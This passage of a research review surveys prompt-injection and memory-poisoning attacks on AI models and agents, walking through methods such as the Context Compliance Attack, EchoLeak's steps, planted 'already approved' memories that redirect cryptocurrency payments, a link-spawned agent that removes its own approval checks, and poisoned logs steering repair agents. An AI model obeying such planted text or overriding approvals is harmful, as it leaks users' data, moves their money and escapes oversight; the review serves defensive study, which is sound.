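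Both kinds worked on all six models tested (o3, two versions of GPT-5.2, and one version each of GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5), even without the undocumented settings. Without those settings, an app's message had the tool role on five of the models and the user role on GPT-5.2 Thinking. For that model, the researchers reworded the planted text as a correction from the user. They ran several new conversations for each combination but didn't publish success rates, so the attack might work nearly every time on one model and only occasionally on another.

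Planted text in a tool's description changed GPT-5.5 Thinking's behaviour, but the model resisted every version that the researchers put in a tool's structured results. Its training therefore seems to help most where developers expect an attack. The researchers also found a function that pre-fills a quotation above the user's message box. The box shows only the beginning of a long quotation but sends all of it, so a user can send planted text without seeing it.

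Wang and colleagues reported the problem to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. OpenAI ruled it out of scope for its bug bounty, which treated prompt injection as model behavior rather than a platform flaw. The undocumented settings were still available in May. Removing them would take away the attacker's highest priority and best disguise, but the basic attack would remain. As a long-term fix, the researchers propose giving each app a separate context and checking anything that passes between them. A model would have to read the text to check it, and the text could mislead that model too.

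The researchers tested only apps they had written, and never submitted them to OpenAI's review. A real attacker's app would have to pass that review, but an app can fetch its messages from its developer's server, and the developer can change those messages after the review.

### Conversation history supplied by the client

A cloud service that relies on the client, meaning the program that sends the request, for the conversation's history has no independent record of what its model said earlier. Mark Russinovich and Ahmed Salem of Microsoft showed how easy this is to exploit in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (March 2025). They call their method the Context Compliance Attack:

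1. The attacker raises a subject that the model would normally refuse to discuss in detail.
2. The attacker adds an invented reply from the assistant to the history. In it, the assistant talks about the subject in general terms and offers to go further.
3. The attacker accepts the offer, and the model continues as if it had made it.

The attack needs no special wording or automatic search, and it worked on most of the leading models tested. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot weren't susceptible to this version because they keep the conversation history on their own servers, where the user can't edit it.

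In Microsoft's demonstration the attacker is the user, which makes it a jailbreak. But the same weakness could harm a user if someone else can change the stored conversation, such as through a malicious browser extension or a break-in at the company that runs the application. If a hospital's application kept its transcripts in an ordinary database, an intruder could insert a fake assistant reply confirming that a patient has no allergies. On the next request, the model would receive it as one of its own earlier replies.

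Microsoft recommends either keeping the conversation history on the server or signing it cryptographically. With signatures, the provider computes a code from each reply using a secret key, and later rejects any reply whose code doesn't match. This would also reject the assistant messages that some developers write as examples for the model to copy. Signing wouldn't help if planted text had led the model to produce the false statement itself, because the reply would have a valid signature.

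### Instructions that wait for another session

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares text planted in an agent's memory to stored cross-site scripting, an old attack on websites. The attacker saves malicious code on a web page, for example in a comment, and the code runs in the browser of everyone who later opens the page. The paper defines *cross-session stored prompt injection* as an attack in which the attacker's influence survives the end of a session, returns to the context in a later one, and changes what the agent does there. The text doesn't have to survive word for word, and it may be stored in a file or an application's database instead of the agent's memory.

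They tested this on an agent modelled on OpenClaw, with simulated tasks in online shopping, travel and finance. In each of 486 cases, the agent received the attacker's text in one session. The researchers then ended the session, deleted the conversation but kept the stored files and memories, and made a normal request in a new session. The results for online shopping show how differently five models can behave:

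| Model | Write rate | Retrieval rate | Activation rate | Cases in which the whole attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 68.4% | 84.6% | 88.4% | 50.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 93.7% | 77.4% | 62.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 98.7% | 68.8% | 66.2% |

The attack had fairly similar overall success rates on GLM-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B, but for opposite reasons. GLM usually didn't save the text but always acted on it when it was retrieved, while Llama saved almost everything and then didn't act on most of it. Once the text was stored, the attack succeeded about 93% of the time on GLM and about 29% of the time on Llama.

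The attack worked in 41.9% of cases across all three kinds of task. Text in files that the harness always loads returned to the agent's context every time, while text that the agent had to search for returned about half the time. Most of these retrieval failures happened because the agent never ran a search.

Success depended even more on the attacker's aim. Attempts to plant false facts worked in 73.6% of cases, attempts to change the agent's actions in 35.5%, and attempts to bias its choices in only 6.8%. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model readily accepts a new fact if it has no reason to doubt it, whereas a planted preference has to override the criteria it is already using. For example, if a user asks for the cheapest flight, a stored preference for one airline may have no effect.

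The agent received the attacker's text as a request, so these write rates may be too high for text that arrives in an email or on a web page. The best of four open-source detectors flagged only 14.8% of the attacks in the first session and 36.2% when the text reappeared in the second.

Such an attack is hard to notice if the agent also does its job properly. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), a note from outside leads an agent to remember the wrong payment recipient, and someone then removes the note. When the user asks for a routine summary in a later session, the agent writes an otherwise normal one that names the attacker's chosen recipient.

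### Persistent attacks on Claude Code and OpenClaw

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) tested the real Claude Code and OpenClaw harnesses in September 2026. The tests used Chinese models, Qwen3-Max and two versions of DeepSeek V4, instead of the Claude models that most Claude Code users have. The attacker publishes a quiz question with a rule hidden in the middle, worded as if the user had written it. For example, the rule could be to invite a certain account to every new calendar event. A user gives the question to the agent and asks for the answer. Later, in a new session, the user asks the agent to create an event.

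The researchers made 360 samples by combining 30 questions with four rules and three formats. The agents saved the rule to memory 67% of the time on Claude Code and 74% on OpenClaw. In later sessions, the rule caused a leak 82% of the time on Claude Code and 56% on OpenClaw. These leak rates seem to count only cases in which the agent had already saved the rule, since the leak rate on Claude Code is higher than the save rate. If so, the whole attack would work about 55% of the time on Claude Code and 41% on OpenClaw.

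How the material arrived made a large difference:

| Format | Claude Code: rule saved | OpenClaw: rule saved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 91% | 99% |
| PDF | 62% | 67% |
| Image | 48% | 55% |

Huang and colleagues think this is because plain text goes straight into the agent's task, while the agent must open a PDF or image with a tool and is then more likely to treat its contents as untrusted. The highest rates therefore apply when a user pastes a stranger's text into a request.

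Claude Code with Qwen3-Max leaked data in 6% of first sessions and 70% of later ones, so a test that stopped after the first session would have missed much of the danger. All the leaks occurred in a simulated workspace, where the email, calendar, shared documents and forms were files on the researchers' computer.

### Demonstrations on commercial assistants

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot among the products on which researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning. Most of these demonstrations consist of a few successful runs. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%. Researchers also tend to adjust an attack until it works and then publish that version. Providers can change a cloud service at any time, so readers often can't repeat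 the test.

In September 2024, Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, showed that a web page could make ChatGPT save an instruction to its long-term memory when a user asked about the page. Following the instruction, ChatGPT added the user's messages to the address of an image on Rehberger's server, so the app sent him the text whenever it tried to display the image. Because the instruction was in memory, this continued in new conversations. OpenAI had earlier closed his report on memory writing, classifying it as a safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. After he demonstrated the data theft, OpenAI updated the macOS app to stop it from sending data this way, but untrusted content could still write to memory.

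In February 2025, Rehberger showed that a document could plant false memories in Google's Gemini. Gemini was less likely to save a memory while processing an untrusted document, so the planted text instructed it to wait until the user next said something like "yes" or "no". The save then appeared to follow from the user's own message. In the demonstration, Gemini stored that the user was 102 years old and believed the Earth was flat. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, partly because the user has to open a malicious document and reply. Gemini also notifies users when it saves a memory, so an attentive user could delete it.

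*EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2025.* Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and files. Aim Labs, a security research group, found that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending one email, which the recipient didn't have to open. The attack combined several weaknesses:

1. The email addressed its instructions to a human reader and didn't mention AI, which got it past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection.
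2. It covered many subjects, so Copilot was likely to retrieve it when the user asked about something at work.
3. Once it was in the context, it told Copilot to put the most sensitive information available into the address of an image, using a link format that Microsoft's link filter missed.
4. The user's browser requested the image automatically. It would have refused to contact the attacker's server directly, so the address went through a Microsoft service that the browser trusted.

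Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said the flaw had affected no customers. The mailbox stored the email until the user asked a question, so the attack needed no separate memory feature.

*Amazon Bedrock Agents, October 2025.* Agents on Bedrock, Amazon's service for building applications on language models, can summarise each session and load the summaries into later ones. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant on Bedrock and had it read a malicious web page. Imitation tags on the page made part of its text look like something outside the conversation, so the summarising model copied the attacker's instructions into the summary. In a later session, they became part of the agent's instructions, and the agent secretly sent the user's booking details to the researchers.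 *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes this as a general problem for any system that lets unchecked content affect stored memory, not a bug specific to Bedrock. Unit 42 recommended turning on Bedrock's optional checks on incoming text and limiting which websites an agent can visit.

*ChatGPT search and memory, November 2025.* The Hacker News' *Researchers Find ChatGPT Vulnerabilities That Let Attackers Trick AI Into Leaking Data* (2025) describes seven weaknesses that Tenable, another security company, reported in ChatGPT running GPT-4o and GPT-5. One again let a web page write to memory when a user asked for a summary, more than a year after Rehberger's demonstration. Another let a malicious page get instructions into the results from ChatGPT's web search component. Those results became part of the conversation,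 and ChatGPT followed the instructions in later replies. OpenAI had fixed some of the seven weaknesses by the time of the report.

*Bad Memory* (2026) compared several products in the same way and found that attack success and how long the planted text lasted varied widely with the system, the model and the attacker's goal. The success or failure of an attack on ChatGPT's memory is therefore weak evidence of whether it would work on Gemini's.

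### The attacks reported in July 2026

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four attacks on AI agents that researchers published within about ten days in July.

The first used Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude act on web pages. In the spring, the security company LayerX had shown that another extension could send Claude for Chrome arbitrary instructions. Anthropic responded by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document. Manifold Security then found that Claude for Chrome didn't check whether a person had made the click that started one of these tasks. Any other extension with permission to run code on Claude's website could fake the click.

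By default, the user has to approve the task before Claude reads anything, but with the "Act without asking" setting on, the task runs immediately. Manifold reported the problem on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying weakness, but The Hacker News (2026) examined the version released on 7 July and found the flaw still there. Anthropic had released no fix by 14 July. This is a borderline case of context poisoning because the attacker can only choose among prompts Anthropic wrote. However, the chosen prompt enters the context as if the user had requested it.

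The second was a memory attack by email. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, gave no sign of this in its reply to the user, and behaved differently in a later session because of the memory. The attacker could send just one email and got no feedback, so the researchers trained a language model beforehand to write such emails, using their own copy of a typical personal agent. The training rewarded emails that got the memory saved and kept the agent's reply free of clues.

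Zhang and colleagues delivered the attack emails through a working mail server, mixed in with harmless ones. The attack succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases (87.5%) on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 (71.4%) on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code development kit and running Claude Sonnet 4.6. With so few cases, chance alone could shift either figure by about ten percentage points. They also tried seven existing attacks under the same conditions, and none was reliable.

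The setting made the attack hard for users to notice. The researchers assumed that users don't see the agent's tool calls and don't routinely check its memory. Some agents check email on a schedule while the user is away and contact the user only if something seems urgent, so they can save a false memory without any conversation taking place. A user who reviewed every change to the agent's memory would be much better protected than these figures suggest.

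*Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, summarises the other two. Katie Paxton-Fear and colleagues found that fewer than ten malicious examples could lead a model to write working but insecure code, even for new tasks. Vedomosti describes this as poisoning the model, which would be training-data poisoning if the examples were part of the model's training. The company PromptArmor studied connectors, which link an assistant to outside services such as email, and found that they often gain new functions after the user has approved them, without the user having any say. A connector that could only read files when the user installed it might later be able to send them.

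A further attack, reported by Zenity Labs, targeted ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which companies use to automate office work. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* explains that the page for creating an agent accepted instructions from a web link and ran them automatically. Clicking such a link could therefore create an agent designed by the attacker. The employee who clicked only had to be logged in, with access to Workspace Agents and at least one service, such as Outlook or Slack, already connected.

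In the demonstration, the new agent connected itself to the employee's services and changed its permission settings so that it never had to ask for approval. Every five minutes it checked the employee's inbox for emails from the attacker, carried out the instructions in them and sent back the results. In Li and colleagues' terms, text from a link had become the standing instructions of an agent that kept running after the employee closed the page.

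## Simulated attacks in medicine, finance and infrastructure

Researchers can't poison an assistant in a working hospital to measure the harm, so they simulate the work. They give a model a task that a doctor, a trader or an engineer might delegate, poison part of its context, and record its advice or actions. The results suggest that models' caution about dangerous subjects gives only limited protection. They provide less evidence about actual harm, because the experiments mostly leave out the professionals who would normally check the output.

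### Unsafe medical advice

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) tested whether planted text could make commercial models recommend dangerous treatments. In each of the 12 scenarios, the attacker wanted the model to recommend a particular treatment. One scenario promotes thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant patient with nausea. Others promote the opioid oxycodone for a headache, or red ginseng for a patient with cancer.

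Each dialogue had six turns. The patient described a complaint, asked for treatment in turn 3 and received a recommendation in turn 4. The patient then asked whether the treatment was safe, and the model gave follow-up advice in turn 6. In the attacked dialogues, software added text to the patient's message in turn 3. In the milder scenarios, this text used details of the patient's case to make the treatment seem suitable. In most of the dangerous ones, it cited invented guidelines or research reviews.

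The researchers ran every scenario three times with the attack and three times without it on three small models, for a total of 216 dialogues. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without an attack. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave it in every attacked dialogue, and Claude 3 Haiku in 30 of 36. After the patient's question about safety, the total for attacked dialogues fell to 75 of 108, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell to 14 of 36. Some of the remaining unsafe recommendations weren't due to the attack. The models still recommended opioids in 18 of 36 attacked dialogues at that point, but also in 10 of 36 dialogues without an attack.

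The paper reports that attacks succeeded in 33 of 36 dialogues with "extremely high" potential harm and 42 of 45 with "high" harm. These counts appear to be swapped, since five scenarios were rated "extremely high" and four "high", with nine attacked dialogues each. If so, the success rate for the "extremely high" group would be 93.3% instead of 91.7%, which hardly affects the conclusion.

In October 2025 the researchers repeated the thalidomide scenario on larger models, with a refined attack that added hidden instructions to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in four of five. None recommended it without the attack. Five runs is a very small sample, so even success in all five is compatible with a true success rate of about 48%.

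These attackers had the unusual advantage of being able to change the patient's own message, as a malicious browser extension might, so the planted text had the user role. The same text on a web page would have arrived in a less trusted role, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a poisoned web page would lead to bad medical advice.

No clinician reviewed the replies, which is realistic for a patient who consults a chatbot at home. Few patients could recognise an invented guideline. Some of the drugs would still have other safeguards, such as a pharmacist who would probably stop a pregnant patient from getting thalidomide. But anyone can buy red ginseng, and the ginseng recommendations were also the most persistent, remaining after the safety question in 41 of 45 dialogues.

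A false statement in a medical record can mislead a model even if the statement contains no instructions. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes. They also used health myths collected from Reddit and 300 short cases written by doctors. In an example from Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice.

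Language models in a study of medical misinformation accepted false information about 32% of the time overall, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). The rate was almost 47% for discharge notes and 9% for Reddit posts. Some models had acceptance rates as high as 63.6%, while OpenAI's models did best. Models were more likely to agree when the user claimed to be a senior clinician who endorsed the advice. Mount Sinai reports that the study tested nine models with over a million prompts, while HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* gives 20 models and over 3.4 million prompts.

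A discharge note reasonably gets more trust than a Reddit post, and an attacker who can alter the note benefits from that trust. The study measured only whether models accepted a claim, so a doctor might still have caught the error before it reached a patient. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes a related experiment in which models often elaborated on invented details in simulated cases. Prompts designed to prevent this reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

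### Hidden text in scans and surgical video

Models that interpret images also process any writing in them. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used this to make models overlook cancer. Their images came from 18 patients with confirmed tumours, three for each of six image types, including CT scans, ultrasound and microscope slides. They planted text telling the model to identify the organ but describe it as healthy.

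The researchers put this text in the written prompt, in the image itself, or in another image that the model received just beforehand. In some images it was too faint or too small for a person to notice easily. Over 594 attacks, the share of cases in which the models missed the tumour rose sharply:

| Model | Tumours missed without attack | Tumours missed with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
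| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint text was about as effective as clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. On Claude 3 Opus, the miss rate was 69% with clear text but 14% with faint text, perhaps because the model couldn't read the faint text. Text in the preceding image generally did less harm than text in the prompt or in the tumour image. This matters for context poisoning, where the instruction has to remain effective until the next image arrives.

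The attacker needs to alter the image before the model receives it. Clusmann and colleagues note that hospitals routinely receive scans from outside practices, sometimes on unprotected discs. No radiologist reviewed the models' reports in the study, but the tumours were all easy to see, so a radiologist who looked at the images would probably have found them. The danger is greatest if a hospital uses the model to decide whether or how soon a radiologist looks at a scan.

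A team that included two of the same researchers later tried similar attacks on surgical video. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, used 100 clips, most of them 30 seconds long. The tasks included detecting bleeding and checking whether a sponge or needle was still inside the patient. For the visual attacks, a small box in the corner of the video imitated the display of another detection system and gave a false result. For the text attack, the researchers put a false statement in the question. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over all tasks:

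| Model | No attack | Box in first frame only | Box in first half | Box throughout | False statement in question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 71% | 54% | 50% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 61% | 29% | 22% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 39% | 26% | 16% | 21% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 44% | 30% | 24% | 21% |

Changing one frame in a typical clip of 750 was enough to reduce accuracy noticeably. The attack also worked in the other direction, reducing Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3% when the box falsely reported bleeding in clips that showed none.

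The researchers also had the models describe the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before deciding whether there was bleeding. The attack made these descriptions less accurate too. On clips with visible bleeding, o4-mini-high described the flow correctly 37% of the time, down from 73%. A surgeon reading the model's explanation might therefore find that it supported the wrong answer.

The attacker in this scenario has to intercept the video between the camera and the model, for example by breaking into the hospital's network. Because the surgical team might notice an unfamiliar box on the screen, the researchers disguised the text as a normal equipment reading in one test on ten clips with bleeding. The disguised text reduced o4-mini-high's accuracy from 80% to 50%, as much as the obvious box did, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered correctly 93% of the time. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues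 conclude that having staff watch the display isn't a sufficient safeguard. This is plausible, but no surgical staff took part in the experiment. A surgeon can also see bleeding directly, whereas a sponge may already be out of sight when someone asks the model about it.

The tests took place in February 2026, on models released in 2024 and 2025. The newer of the two Gemini models resisted the attacks much better than the older one, so current models may do better still. But Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly only half the time when the false box stayed on screen.

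### Poisoned collections of medical images

Some medical systems help a model interpret a scan by retrieving the most similar image from a reference collection and giving the model that image's report. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) poisoned such collections without knowing which scans or questions users would submit.

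Chest X-rays look much alike, so any new one has many close matches in the collection, and a planted image has to outrank them all. The attack first takes a sample of the collection and sorts its images into 40 groups by similarity. For each group $c$, it calculates $\mu_c$, the average vector of the images nearest the group's centre. It then repeatedly makes tiny changes to an image $x$ so that its vector moves closer to $\mu_c$:

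$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(i)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^{(i)}), \mu_c)\big)\Big)$$

Here $f$ converts an image to a vector, $\mathcal{L}$ measures the similarity of two vectors, and $\alpha$ is the size of each change. The gradient $\nabla_x$ shows whether each pixel should become lighter or darker to increase the similarity. The operation $\Pi$ keeps every pixel within 16 brightness levels (out of 255) of its original value, so the image still looks normal.

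GPT-5 then rewrites the report that accompanies the image. In early tests of this kind of attack, models often recognised and corrected blatant medical errors, so the rewritten reports contain errors within the range of normal medical disagreement. They may change "acute" to "chronic", replace a diagnosis with one that looks similar on a scan, or recommend a check-up in six months where the original advised an immediate scan.

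The attacker added 40 entries, fewer than 1% of the collection. This reduced performance by an average of 8.78% across five models and five datasets. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, and the tasks ranged from answering questions about X-rays to classifying tissue samples.

GPT-5's results on yes/no questions about one set of chest X-rays show how such an attack could go unnoticed. The paper reports scores on a scale where guessing counts as zero. In ordinary percentages, GPT-5 answered about 81% correctly without retrieval and 87% with a clean collection. With the poisoned collection, it got 82% or 83%, depending on the retriever. A hospital that compared the system's average accuracy with the model's accuracy on its own would see no sign of trouble. But on the questions where the system retrieved a planted entry, accuracy was only 75%. (Those questions may have been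 harder to begin with, so the attack may not account for the whole difference.)

No doctor reviewed the answers. The errors would be hard to catch in review because they resemble ordinary differences of opinion. But the attacker must be able to add entries to the collection. A hospital can control who adds entries more easily than it can control incoming emails, though this is harder if the collection includes material from many institutions.

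### Agents that control cryptocurrency

Unlike medical models, whose advice a person usually carries out, financial agents can move money themselves. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on ElizaOS, a free framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Agents built with it managed more than $25 million at the time.

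The researchers connected an agent to the social network X and to a wallet of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. A stranger replied to one of the agent's posts, asking it to send 0.001 ether to another account. The agent did so without anyone reviewing the payment, first on a test network and then with real money. The researchers could stop this simple attack by marking text from X as untrusted data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it.

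In a second demonstration, on a test network, the researchers attacked the agent's memory. ElizaOS agents can talk to people on several platforms and keep a single history for all of them. On the chat service Discord, an attacker sent the agent a message containing an invented conversation, formatted like the agent's own records, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. Later, when a user on X asked the agent to send ether to someone, the agent sent it to the attacker instead.

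Patlan and colleagues divide the context at time $t$ into the user's prompts $p_t$, outside data $d_t$, fixed knowledge $k$ and the interaction history $h_t$. The memory attack adds planted text $\delta_h$ only to the history:

$$(p_t, d_t, k, h_t) \;\to\; (p_t, d_t, k, h_t \oplus \delta_h)$$

The user's request is genuine and the outside data contains nothing suspicious when the payment takes place, so a filter that examines only these two parts would not detect the attack.

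To compare the two attacks, the researchers built CrAIBench, a benchmark of simulated cryptocurrency tasks. The main test used 135 multi-step tasks, 564 attacks and four models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The researchers planted the same instructions in either a tool's reply or the agent's memory, and counted how often the agent carried out the attacker's goal. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model, planted tool replies almost never worked, but planted memories succeeded 55.1% of the time.

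Some of this difference may come from the wording around the instructions. The researchers introduced the instructions in tool replies as an important message to the model, a standard format from another benchmark, but introduced the memories with a neutral phrase. Models may have learned to distrust the more dramatic wording. The researchers also put the memories directly into the context, so 55.1% is an activation rate, and the full attack would succeed less often.

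In some tests, the agent's instructions required it to get the user's confirmation before any financial transaction. This requirement helped considerably against planted tool replies but much less against planted memories. One planted instruction stated that the user had already approved the action and that no confirmation was necessary. When the model itself has to enforce a rule, an attacker's text can persuade it that the rule doesn't apply.

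The general benchmarks AgentDojo and MemoryDojo include attacks on ordinary banking assistants, but the success rates given earlier combine banking with other kinds of work. The stakes also differ, because a bank can sometimes block or recall a suspicious transfer, but nobody can reverse a confirmed payment on Ethereum.

### Logs that an attacker can write

Companies increasingly use agents to find and repair faults in their computer systems. These agents read telemetry, which consists of the logs, measurements and request records that the systems produce. Outsiders can influence this data by using a company's website. For example, if a visitor requests a product that doesn't exist, the system may log the error along with text that the visitor's browser sent.

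Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, turned this into an attack. They assume an attacker who has no account on the company's systems and doesn't know which model or agent it uses. (Earlier research on poisoning automated network defences had assumed an attacker who was already inside.) The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker examines the public parts of the system to find out what software it runs, and picks a harmful "repair". This could be replacing a database program with an old version that has a known security hole.
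2. The attacker sends faulty requests that cause errors. They contain text that the system copies into its logs, which gives a false explanation of the fault and recommends the repair.
3. The attacker triggers an alert, for instance by requesting a large number of pages that don't exist.
4. The agent investigates the alert and finds the false explanation. It proposes or carries out the repair, and the attacker exploits the security hole.

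The researchers wrote a program that automates the attack and tested it on agents using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) gives the average success rate as 90% and lists three prompt-injection detectors that the attack evaded. The attack text supplies a plausible diagnosis rather than telling the agent to abandon its job, so the agent does harm by trying to do its job well.

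Some of these agents carry out repairs themselves, while others recommend them to an engineer. Pasquini and colleagues designed the attack for both cases by choosing repairs that look like common, valid solutions. The 90% rate applies to the agents, however, and an engineer might well question installing a years-old database program. Engineers who work through dozens of alerts at night would be easier to fool. The main scenario also assumes that the company doesn't know about this kind of attack, which is less reasonable now that the paper is public.

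Security analysts face a similar problem, because the intruder has written part of the logs they study after a break-in. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) presents an agent for investigating intrusions into cloud systems and describes how it might fail. The agent might adopt the intruder's version of events, search systems outside the investigation, or report false evidence to a human analyst, who may believe it because the rest of the report is accurate. The paper bases these risks on reasoning about the agent's design, not on an attack against it.

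The paper proposes separating data the cloud provider recorded, such as the time of a request, from data the intruder's software supplied, such as the name it reported. The harness would then limit the length of the software-supplied data and mark it as untrusted. The tested version does this only when it picks the details it uses to link events.

*HunterAgent* (2026) reports measurements of an attack, although its attacker forges records instead of writing persuasive text. The system reconstructs an intrusion from computer and network logs, partly by checking whether network traffic supports a suspected link between two events. The attacker added fake network records, equal to 5% of a computer's daily total, to make false links pass this check. Precision, the share of reported findings that were correct, fell from 90.4% to 81.7%, so the share of wrong findings almost doubled. The share of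 real events that the system found fell only from 81.5% to 80.4%.

When the attacker instead deleted 10% of the records of new programs starting, precision fell only to 88.2%, but the system found just 76.9% of real events. Forged records therefore mainly waste investigators' time or cast suspicion on the wrong activity, while missing records help the intruder stay hidden. All these tests, including the one used for comparison, assumed that the intruder had already damaged some of the logs.

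### AI in industrial control

Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes, such as pumping water at a waterworks. A harmful repair there could damage machinery or injure people. CISA, the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, published official guidance with eight other agencies on 3 December 2025, titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The nine agencies come from seven countries.

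The risks in the guidance include models of an industrial process becoming less accurate over time and AI systems bypassing safety procedures. Cyber Compliance Watch summarises the guidance's four principles: operators should understand the risks particular to AI, consider carefully where to use it, test and audit it continually, and keep people in charge of safety. They should also include AI in their security incident response plans.

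The advice covers many kinds of AI and doesn't show how often poisoning would succeed in a power station. The experiments on IT operations are the closest available comparison, but their results may not apply there. An attacker can write to a website's logs from anywhere, whereas a pump's readings normally come from equipment inside the plant. Maintenance notes and suppliers' manuals would be easier to poison, if an assistant reads those too.

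### Write access, reversibility and time to detection

The success rates above are hard to compare because the tasks and the attackers' positions differ so much. At a given success rate, the damage an attack would do depends partly on who can write to the context, whether anyone can reverse the resulting action, and how soon someone would notice. The experiments mostly didn't measure the last two, so the entries in those columns are judgements based on how each system works.

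| Setting | Who can write to the context | Can anyone reverse the result? | When would someone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient using a chatbot | Someone who controls a browser extension or the app | Yes, until the patient takes the drug | Perhaps only when symptoms appear |
| Cancer scan | Anyone who handles the image before the model does | The report can be corrected, but lost treatment time can't be recovered | At once if a radiologist looks, otherwise perhaps months later |
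| Surgical video | Someone between the camera and the model | Often, if the team notices in time | Seconds for bleeding, possibly weeks for a sponge |
| Medical reference collection | Anyone who can add an entry | The entry can be deleted, but treatment may already have followed | Slowly, since average accuracy changes little |
| Cryptocurrency agent | Anyone who can send it a message | No | When the owner or the recipient checks the payment |
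| IT operations agent | Anyone who can use the public website | The software change, yes, but not the theft of data | The change is visible at once, though its purpose may not be |

The first column can change the order of priorities. Any stranger can reach the cryptocurrency agent, while an attacker must first break in to attack surgical video. The health-record agents in the memory experiments fall between these, since the attacker was an ordinary user who shared the agent with others.

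The attack on ElizaOS's memory shows how the three questions relate. Any member of the Discord channel could write to the history that the agent used on every platform. The transaction was public and the agent's reply was visible on X, so the user could have noticed within minutes, but the payment couldn't be reversed once the network had confirmed it.

The second and third questions have to be considered together, because what matters is whether someone notices the error while it is still reversible. Suppose an agent makes $n$ payments a day with an average value of $v$, and the attack diverts a share $q$ of them. The owner notices after $T$ days, and a payment can be recalled for $W$ days. The expected loss is then about

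$$L = n\,v\,q\,\max(0,\; T - W)$$

With four $500 payments a day and CrAIBench's 55% as a rough value for $q$, the attack diverts $1,100 a day. If the owner notices after three days, the loss is $3,300 on Ethereum, where $W$ is zero. The loss would be $2,200 with a payment service that allowed recalls for one day, and nothing with one that allowed them for three days.

Faster detection alone can't prevent all losses on Ethereum, because at least one $500 payment has gone by the time anyone notices, so the check has to come before the payment. Patlan and colleagues suggest a fixed list of approved addresses or a confirmation sent to the user's phone. A list is a nuisance for anyone who often pays new people. A confirmation would work only if it showed the address the agent is actually about to pay and the user noticed that a string of 40 letters and digits was wrong.

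## Red-teaming contests and developers' own tests

In most experiments so far, a single research team wrote the attacks. Red-teaming contests pay outsiders to break AI models with the developers' consent. They involve hundreds of attackers, use recent models and score everyone by the same rule. Developers also test their own models before release, and some publish how often attacks succeed after one, ten or a hundred attempts. These sources show that resistance to planted commands has improved a lot, but they provide much less evidence about planted text that stays in memory before taking effect.

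In its own tests in 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's models were easier than leading American ones to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains why it then turned to contests. Real attackers keep inventing attacks and adapt them to their target, so a model can do well against a fixed list of known attacks and still be easy to fool.

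### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

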